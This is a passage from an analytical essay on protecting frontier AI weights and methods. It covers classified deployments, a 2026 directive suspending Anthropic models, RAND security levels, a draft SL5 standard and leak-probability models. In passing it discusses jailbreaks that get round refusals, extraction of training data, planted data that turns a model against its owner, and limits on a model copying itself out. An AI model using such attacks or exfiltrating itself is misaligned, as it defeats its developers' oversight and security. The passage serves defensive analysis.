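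Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run on machines inside them. The company then depends on government administrators to guard its weights, and both Snowden and Schulte had administrators' privileges. The government also takes a risk, because a company's engineers can learn something about a customer's work just by installing a model and fixing its faults. Each supplier needs a facility clearance and its own cleared staff, and the number of suppliers will probably grow. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it also orders a review of procurement so that the military can take on models from several vendors more quickly.

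### Training a model on secrets

So far, these models have only used classified documents as input when answering users' questions, which does not change their weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a plan for companies such as OpenAI or xAI to train military versions of their models on classified material like surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

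The training would take place in accredited data centres, where technicians would combine a copy of the model with the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see it only in rare cases, and only with a suitable clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

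The Decoder does not mention who would own the newly trained weights, which would contain both a company's trade secrets and the government's information. Officials could probably classify the trained copy, even though the original model belongs to the company, because the Obama administration's classification order covers information produced by or for the government.

Training also makes compartmentalisation harder. Suppose the Navy trains one model on reports from a satellite programme, a network of human sources and a submarine project. An analyst cleared only for the submarine project asks the model how reliable the reports about a certain harbour are. The best answer might be that the reports come from an official who works there, which the analyst is not cleared to know.

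An ordinary database can keep analysts from reading reports they aren't authorised to see by checking their names against an access list before it opens a file. But training a model on those reports makes small adjustments to billions of numbers rather than storing each report as a separate file, and nobody can reliably identify and lock the numbers that hold a particular secret. Models can also repeat what they learned word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) showed that querying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could recover hundreds of passages from its training data, some with people's names and telephone numbers. Even a model that never repeats a report could combine hints from several compartments into a conclusion that no single report contains.

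Developers could train the model to refuse such questions, but users often find ways around refusals, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no company could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Training a separate model for each compartment would be safer but cost more, and none of the models could make connections across compartments, which is much of the reason to train on the data. Agencies could instead limit a single model to people cleared for all of its training data, but that would leave very few users.

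The safest arrangement is probably close to current practice, in which secrets stay in a database and the model receives only documents that the user is allowed to read. The Pentagon's plan would give up some of that protection in exchange for a model that understands military material better. It would also put secrets from many sources into one set of files, which a thief could copy and query at leisure.

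### The order to bar foreign nationals

Only US citizens can normally hold a US security clearance, so classified AI work already excludes many of the people who build frontier models. In June 2026 the government applied a similar rule to a commercial product. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 as a restricted version of Mythos 5, a more capable model offered only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability.

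At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak.

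Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It did not say why, but companies that sell software online rarely know their users' citizenship and cannot establish it from an address or payment card. Amazon Web Services, which resells Anthropic's models, also removed them in all regions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

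American allies also lost access. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, they included Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists asked the government to withdraw the order, arguing that it took a useful tool away from defenders.

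The effect on staff could have been more serious than the effect on customers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that barring foreign nationals from a company's models would essentially stop its research. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the US think tank MacroPolo, helps explain why. It examined researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are a rough guide, because they record where people studied rather than their citizenship, and they include universities as well as companies. Still, they suggest a strict citizenship rule could remove a large part of a research team at once.

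Such a rule seems unlikely to prevent many leaks. It would have excluded Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who is awaiting trial, but not Snowden, Martin, Schulte or Teixeira, who were all Americans. Hackers can also get around nationality checks on customers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said that they already buy American identities on the black market to reach restricted models.

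Excluding researchers from classified work can itself send their knowledge abroad. In 1950 US officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California, over alleged Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became the leading figure in its missile programme. An AI researcher who loses access because of their nationality could take years of algorithmic insights to a foreign employer.

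### How the Mythos tests became public

The day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned a secret test of Mythos at a public hearing. He was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and said Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source.

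*The Economist* repeated the remark, and people on social media turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The agencies had been using the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that no outsider had broken in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

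On June 23 an unnamed US official gave a more cautious account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their software. The official said Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

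Finding a vulnerability is different from exploiting it, and "certain vulnerabilities" could mean far fewer systems than "almost all". Warner was repeating a conversation and may have dropped its qualifications, and a dramatic result helped his case for testing. The official had reasons to play down weaknesses in government networks. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic would comment, so the public has no document that could settle the matter. The official's version seems more likely because it fits Joshi's caution and describes the test more precisely.

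Warner's remark was a leak only if the result was protected information, which no official appears to have confirmed. Prosecutors could not have charged him in any case, because the US Constitution protects what members of Congress say in hearings. General Groves relied on seven legislators who promised to stay silent about the Manhattan Project, but Warner needed a public argument because he was trying to change the law. Once he had spoken, the government could correct the exaggeration only if someone disclosed more about the test.

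### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Their job is to coordinate federal AI policy so that America keeps its lead, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

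The group adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period that should end around February 12, 2027, with a report to Trump on AI's risks and the government's role. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the administration can extend the work or transfer it to an agency. At the meeting, the group also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

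Michael's committee on reporting and response is the most important part of the task force for leak prevention. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes the White House as saying he will develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". OpenAI did not tell the FBI when an intruder got into its internal forum in 2023. With a working early-warning system, officials might have heard about the intrusion within days and could have compared it with others elsewhere.

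*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. The force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether notification should become a legal duty. Until it does, a company can still choose not to report an incident because it is too embarrassing. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

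A reporting system would also create a central list of break-ins and unrepaired faults at every major AI company, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. The government has failed to protect sensitive data before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which Kupor now runs, admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its contact point with Clayton's group. One of the task force's aims is to stop foreign states from misusing American AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The two bodies could make it easier to connect a company's report of a suspicious employee with a criminal investigation.

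On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government and companies were already developing secret safety measures. Lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc", and technology companies offered ideas that would keep their federal contracts going. There are good reasons to hide exactly how a company detects a dangerous model or a thief, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures work, or whether companies with valuable contracts have negotiated weak ones.

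### Is there a covert programme?

Official documents and press reports on these efforts contain no evidence of a covert US programme to build a frontier model. The government has announced its largest AI projects. One of these, the Genesis Mission, joins 24 companies with the Department of Energy's national laboratories for scientific research, according to Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025). A public law also requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The Super Intelligence Force is not a research laboratory, as the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out.

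The lack of public evidence does not rule out a covert programme. The National Reconnaissance Office operated for 31 years before the government acknowledged it, and anyone searching public records in its first decade would have found almost nothing. A separate frontier laboratory would be harder to hide, because it would need huge amounts of electricity, tens of thousands of advanced chips and researchers whose colleagues would notice that they had stopped publishing. A project inside an existing AI company would be much easier to hide, since the company already has the power, chips and staff.

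The NSA's use of Mythos is modest evidence against the existence of a secret government model of similar ability. If the agency had one, it would have had less need to test its networks with a commercial product and less reason to negotiate for renewed access after the June directive. But even then, it might have wanted to know what attackers could do with a model like Mythos.

### One government project or several companies?

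Some people want the government to run, or at least direct, a single American AI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would step in by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, with companies perhaps taking part much as defence contractors do. One of his main reasons was that he thought no start-up could defend itself against China's intelligence services.

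The government would have legal advantages in preventing leaks. It could classify weights and insights that it owned, investigate staff far more thoroughly than a private employer can, and prosecute leakers under the Espionage Act. It could also decline to sell the model, which would eliminate customers and many suppliers as possible sources of leaks. A single project would also end competition for staff among American AI companies, so researchers, like the builders of spy satellites, would have no domestic rival to take secrets to.

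If frontier AI work were concentrated in one project, a single successful spy could reach what several companies now keep from one another. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, think the overall effect on security is unclear, partly because a central project would probably attract more serious attacks.

Much depends on whether the companies hold the same secrets. Suppose five of them have all discovered the same training method, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing it to a foreign state in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is

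1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

A single project would protect that method better even if its own risk were 20 percent. If each company instead has a different secret, then on average the separate companies lose 10 percent of the secrets in a year, while the single project loses 20 percent if one breach exposes everything. These numbers are invented. The first situation probably fits basic methods better, since researchers change jobs often and laboratories quickly copy one another. The second may fit finished weights better, because each company trains its own.

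The government's record gives reason to doubt that a state project would be safer. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the CIA let developers share administrator passwords on the network that held its hacking tools, and the Mythos test found flaws in classified systems. The move itself would also be dangerous. Thousands of people would need clearances, and Top Secret investigations have recently taken about seven months each. Managers under pressure to keep ahead of China would be tempted to let researchers start before their investigations were finished. Researchers without US citizenship might have to leave, taking what they know with them.

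On security grounds alone, the case for merging the companies is weak in the short term. A single project might protect methods better once it had vetted its staff and built its defences, but much could leak while it was forming. The government could get many of the same benefits sooner by requiring companies to meet a common security standard and helping them with vetting and counterintelligence. Companies would still compete for researchers, however, and standards for buildings and computers can't stop people from changing jobs.

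## A proposed standard for AI sites that states cannot rob

Before a government could hold AI companies to a common security standard, someone would have to decide which attackers a site must be able to stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most from government, security firms and AI companies, before proposing a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The paper lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers by the people, time and money available for one operation, and matches a security level to each group.

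| Level | Attackers to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
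| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders usually act alone, but they appear at SL3 because their access makes up for their lack of money. Linwei Ding at Google and Joshua Schulte at the CIA were SL3 threats. Klaus Fuchs probably was not, since Soviet intelligence was running him as part of one of its most important operations.

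The same country can carry out attacks at both SL4 and SL5. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year but only a handful at SL5, so a company's risk depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants what it has. RAND also described SL5 protection more cautiously. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it faces, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

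In 2024 RAND advised companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people read them, start insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to test their defences. Most of these steps were feasible within about a year, but frontier companies had not yet fully taken them. RAND also concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that some of the necessary defences might take five years to develop and install.

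### Where companies stand now

The best public estimate of where companies stand is vague. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels, mainly levels 1 and 2, and that companies could probably begin work on level 3 now. It draws on published literature and experts, including 20 who contributed to a workshop in May 2025, rather than on inspections of companies.

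Ding's uploads at Google, which went unnoticed for a long time, fit this estimate because SL3 includes stopping insiders. Some companies have since closed off parts of their offices, but that falls far short of SL5.

### What the SL5 standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contains 43 controls in ten families. About 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators make up the group's technical side. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

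The controls add to a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. The first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's rules for Impact Level 6 networks.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that has almost automated its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could disconnect the model from the internet. This avoids rather than solves the problem that RAND called infeasible in 2024, since a model that customers use online would still lack SL5 protection.

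Every computer connected to the protected network must be in a **Red Zone**, which follows selected US intelligence agency rules for rooms holding compartmented information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and people enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. If OpenAI's executives had met in a Red Zone, these rules might have kept the hidden recorder out of their meetings.

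The draft also requires chips that protect a model even after an attacker takes over the computer that hosts them. The chips would decrypt data only internally, run only code with an approved digital signature, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but their memory isolation depends on the host's processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Companies would have to check the origin of their hardware and make subcontractors accept the same security terms as the main supplier.

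The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights stay in **Weight Enclaves**, smaller networks that each occupy a single site and run only tested and signed code. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there, but they can experiment under looser rules elsewhere in the protected network. Data from outside goes first to a separate area for screening, because an attacker could plant text that corrupts a model or turns it against its owner. Thiergart and colleagues admit that existing screening methods are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

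The standard would sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and people at the upper levels would also sit interviews. Depending on their level, staff might have to report foreign contacts and travel, and accept limits on second jobs and on what they do after leaving. The company would screen staff again every 13 to 18 months. Sensitive operations on the model weights would need two people's approval.

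Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. All access points to the protected network are in Red Zones, so if the rules are taken literally, every researcher who uses the network would need either that level of vetting or a constant escort. The draft describes that level as one for people with custody of the weights, so a later version will probably have to relax one of these rules to be practical.

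Chips have the most rigid deadline because designers must include the security features before they send a design to the factory. A company that asks too late has to wait for the next generation. Secure buildings take years to plan and construct, and companies also need time to vet staff and train the people who do the vetting. The task force wants companies to start this work now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its target date is consistent with RAND's 2024 estimate of about five years, but a company that started when the draft came out in March 2026 would have only two or three years.

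### How fast weights and ideas can leave

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At 10 megabytes a second, copying it out takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A thief could do that over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days.

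These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. Someone who tried to stay hidden by using only 1 percent of it would need 116 days at the faster speed and almost 32 years at the slower one. The limit would also slow down a model copying itself out. It would not stop anyone from carrying a storage device out, so the company still needs guards, locks and the two-person rule.

Some ordinary work could continue at the slower speed. A hundred kilobytes a second is roughly 17,000 words a second, so the connection could serve 1,000 copies of a model that each wrote 17 words a second. A company with automated researchers might run many more copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or moving data-heavy systems into the enclave. They have not set a speed limit, which would depend on the size of the model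 and the expected attacker. The method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

Such a limit on connection speed cannot protect a training method, because the method is far too small. A 500-word explanation is about 3,000 bytes and would cross the slower connection in 0.03 seconds. To delay it for 116 days, the company would have to slow the connection to about one character an hour. A researcher could also explain the method in conversation, so the company has to rely on compartments.

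### Protecting training methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of ways to steal algorithmic insights includes all 38 ways of stealing weights and six more. Most of the additions involve people or places rather than computer networks. An attacker might question a former employee, draw a researcher into conversation, watch an office or read a screen over someone's shoulder. Prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu of doing something similar at a coffee shop near Palo Alto. The experts RAND consulted considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat, and thought even amateurs could get information from former employees.

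The value of a method has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind today's language models is one of the most important ideas in AI, but it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Many researchers, engineers and support staff also need to know a method before a company can use it. Weights are easier to restrict because most people can use a model without being able to copy it.

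A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately. A thief who steals a method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but can use it to improve several generations of models, so the method may be worth more than the weights to a well-equipped rival.

RAND illustrates its levels for insights with an invented company. One team has found a cheaper way to train models, and Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how the results depend on the training data. At level 1 she can open the other team's files and read the whole method. At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who gives her a summary.

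From level 3, the company gives each compartment a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone in the other compartment prepares a summary without the sensitive details, and software records the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Two people there write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

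Each level also brings wider restrictions. Level 1 is mostly basic computer security. Level 2 adds security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers. Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. At level 4, employees face strict rules on foreign travel, must report certain relationships and must take holidays, partly so that their stand-ins can notice anything odd. Level 5 requires government clearances or an equivalent, bans remote work on the protected methods, and may require people to live on site. Researchers at level 5 would be isolated as scientists were at Los Alamos, but they would not have the open discussion that Oppenheimer secured in return for that isolation.

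### How much research would slow down

The strict rules could delay work. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights, so they would have to test and sign their code before each run. Training one model across several sites might become impractical, because enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, so staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which is very difficult if nobody may work in more than one top compartment.

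No one seems to have measured the slowdown in AI research. The experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about whether the protection from the highest security levels was worth the cost, but they did not really dispute that those levels are costly or that a company needs strong measures against states.

A simple example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of a rival, and strict security slows its research by 10 percent. Over a year it loses 1.2 months of its lead. If a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead, security has to reduce the annual chance of theft by at least

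1.2 ÷ 12 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points,

to be worthwhile on these terms. With a lead of only three months, the necessary reduction is 40 points. The figures are invented and leave out the harm a thief could do with the model. They still suggest that a company with a small lead has little commercial reason to accept strict rules, even if the public would benefit from them.

Both documents describe ways to reduce the delay. Thiergart and colleagues allow rapid experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, and speculatively suggest training at separate sites that exchange updates once a day by courier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at only level 2. Researchers could then talk fairly freely, but a determined insider or criminal group could probably steal their methods.

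### Other objections

An SL5 site would also be expensive, though Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Companies would have to pay for much of it before they knew whether they needed it. The task force argues that paying early keeps the option of SL5 open, since some protections cannot be added quickly. This argument is strong for chip features, which have a fixed design deadline, but weaker for a shielded building that may never hold a model worth a billion-dollar attack. RAND leaves that judgement to each company, though it warned in 2024 that one security team's decisions could affect people far outside the company.

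Private companies may be unable to reach SL5 without government help. They cannot see the records that government investigators use, and employment and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how they monitor staff. Some of the best encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors. The draft also lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings, but leaves open whether that gives outsiders any real assurance. It lists these gaps and suggests filling them with classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Each of these would take time and depend on officials the company does not control.

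Some readers will doubt that any site could withstand a state that spends years and a billion dollars on a single theft, since even Los Alamos could not keep out Soviet spies. Thiergart and colleagues propose layers of defence, including a data limit that still works if the other layers fail. According to later RAND work, strict compartments also force a spy service to mount a separate operation for each secret. These defences are more convincing for weights than for methods, because one person can still give away an idea. It is also hard to test whether a site could withstand such an attack, because only a few states could carry one out and a successful one might never become public.

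AI progress may be so rapid that secrets don't last long enough to justify these protections. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a company has demonstrated a new capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. More people then have a reason to acquire it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need only an eighth as much after two years. But researchers published many of their methods during that period, so progress might spread more slowly if companies kept more of them secret.

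Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. They advise companies to consider this before deciding what to protect. It makes little sense to compartmentalise a method that rivals will probably discover next month. A secure building and a vetted workforce are easier to justify because they can protect new methods after rivals have discovered the current ones.

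## How the chance of exposure grows with people and time

Before paying for vetted staff and shielded buildings, a company would want to know how long its secrets are likely to last. Past cases only partly support the common assumption that a secret shared by thousands comes out within a few years.

| Secret | People inside | How long it held | Who learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the peak, most of whom did not know it | About three years | Rival |
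| HEXAGON satellite's camera system | More than 1,000 around Danbury, plus other contractors | Over 40 years | Public, when the government declassified it |
| F-117's shape | Probably a few thousand | Seven years from first flight | Public and rivals together, from an official photograph |
| KH-11 satellite's ability to take pictures | Unknown, but the manual had at least 350 copies | More than a year | Rival |
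| Soviet biological weapons programme | About 65,000, of whom probably a few thousand knew much | 18 years from rival governments, 20 from the public | Rival |
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet users' data | At most 30,000 | Six years | Public and rivals together |
| CIA hacking tools | Unknown | Unknown, but the theft went unnoticed for about a year | Public and rivals together, as far as anyone knows |
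| Google's AI data-centre designs | Thousands could open the files | Unknown, but the copying went unnoticed for about 19 months | Linwei Ding, who was founding a rival company |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning method | Unknown | Until the month of release | Public and rivals together |
| Mythos test on classified networks | Unknown | Probably a few months | Public and rivals together |

Headcount alone explains little of the difference in how long these programmes stayed secret. The Soviet programme had about half as many people as the Manhattan Project but stayed hidden from rival governments six times as long. Some of the durations are minimums, because the US government announced the atomic bomb and HEXAGON itself, and those secrets might otherwise have lasted longer.

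A programme can also look secure to the public for years after a rival has learned its most important secrets, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Grimes's formula

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal *PLOS ONE*. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon have collapsed. Suppose each of N insiders has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year. If exposures occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

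L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. For PRISM, he used the NSA's whole staff of 30,000 and six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years. For unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, he used 500 people and six years. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p. The results were 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. He used the lowest in his main calculations, to favour the conspirators.

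Grimes made an error when he also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die. His curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible, as a reader pointed out three days after publication (nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for changing groups with one that adds up the risk year by year. The formula for a constant number of people and his main conclusions still stand.

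The corrected method is right for a real programme because former employees still know what they learned. Suppose a project has 1,000 posts and replaces a fifth of its staff every year. Over ten years, current and former staff together know the secret for 20,000 person-years, twice as many as if nobody had left. At Grimes's lowest p, this turnover raises the chance of exposure from 4 to 8 percent.

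### What the formula gives

For 125,000 people over three years, with p at 4.09 in a million, the yearly rate is about 0.40, and

L = 1 − exp(−3 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70, or 70 percent.

This is somewhat too high for the Manhattan Project, which reached that size only in 1944. For 5,000 people over the same period, the chance is about 6 percent. If p is 100 times higher, the chance is about 93 percent. A change of that size is not extreme, since Grimes's own estimates differ by a factor of 60. In the discussion nmrqip had started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general p from three such different cases. The journal's editor answered that three estimates were better than none.

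The formula itself also has a flaw. The yearly rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can never exceed one, however many people are involved. Even a billion insiders would have only a 63 percent chance of exposing a secret within a year, and would need three years to reach 95 percent. This limit depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) ran the calculation in weeks, and the chance of exposure for 886,640 drug-company employees reached 95 percent in 45 weeks. With the yearly version, it would take the same people just over three years.

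Using p × N as the yearly rate removes the limit:

L = 1 − exp(−pNt).

The 6 percent barely changes, but 70 percent becomes 78 and 93 becomes almost 100. The calculations below use this version.

### Why 1,500 leaks did not expose the bomb

The Manhattan Project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks. Spread over 125,000 people and three years, that is about 4 per 1,000 person-years, which is roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest p. The true rate was probably higher, because the official history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes counts cases only from September 1943. If those cases are spread over two years instead of three, the rate is 6 per 1,000 person-years.

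Cleared contractors today seem to leak less, or at least to report less. Dividing GAO's figure of 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025 by the roughly one million contractors with clearances in 2019 gives a rate of just under 1 per 1,000 person-years. This is only loosely comparable with the wartime rate, because wartime investigators also pursued loose talk that nobody would report now.

A small disclosure rarely exposes a whole project, because most leakers know only a fragment and most listeners cannot tell what it means. A preacher who mentions uranium 235, for example, does not reveal a bomb project. Wartime censors could also withdraw a story before it spread. If one leak in a thousand had exposed everything, the Manhattan Project would have had one or two exposures on average. It had none before Hiroshima, which was lucky but not very surprising.

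Grimes assumes that any leak by an insider is enough to expose a secret. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, shows that this assumption is wrong even for PRISM. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward. None of them got the surveillance acknowledged because, unlike Snowden, they could not prove enough of it. Grimes's p therefore combines the chance that somebody talks with the chance that others believe them. Networks that let one person copy a million documents raise the chance of being believed more than the chance that somebody talks.

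A rival intelligence service needs less evidence to believe a leak, and can ask its source for more. At least four spies worked at Los Alamos during the war, when its staff worked perhaps 5,000 person-years in total. That is 0.8 spies per 1,000 person-years, about 200 times Grimes's lowest p. At the same rate, a laboratory of 500 people would have a 70 percent chance of having at least one spy within three years. Los Alamos was an exceptional target, but some AI companies may be too.

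### Testing the other assumptions

Grimes could study only secrets that had been exposed, because nobody can count those still hidden. If three other programmes of PRISM's size had stayed secret for the same six years, p would be a quarter of his estimate and the Manhattan figure would fall from 78 to 32 percent. Grimes acknowledged that relying on exposed secrets could bias p upwards, but thought his other choices more than offset this.

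One of those choices was to count whole institutions. Most of the NSA's 30,000 employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 knew about it, the chance of exposure per informed person would be 100 times higher, about 409 in a million. Grimes's lowest p is a risk per employee, so it suits a programme like the Manhattan Project, where most of the 125,000 people did not know its purpose. For 5,000 people who understand a secret, the higher p is more appropriate, and the 6 percent estimate is probably far too low.

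The start date for Tuskegee is also disputed. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment and withholding it was clearly wrong. Hagen argues that the doctors had deceived their patients since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Counting from 1932 would lower p to about 2.6 in a million and the Manhattan figure to 62 percent. Tuskegee is an odd case whichever date is used, because the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout.

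Real insiders also don't act independently. They share offices, grievances and news, and a scandal can make many of them willing to talk at once. Suppose insiders in one programme out of ten are ten times as likely as average to expose it, and insiders in the other nine never would. The average p is unchanged, but the average chance of exposure for programmes of 125,000 people over three years drops from 78 to about 10 percent. This is because the one leaky programme is almost certain to be exposed, so additional leakers there make little difference. A manager who knows only the average cannot tell which kind of programme he is running. The importance of the work may also change p. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay, lists among the objections to its own scenario that people are more likely to leak as a development becomes more important.

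### How compartments change the number

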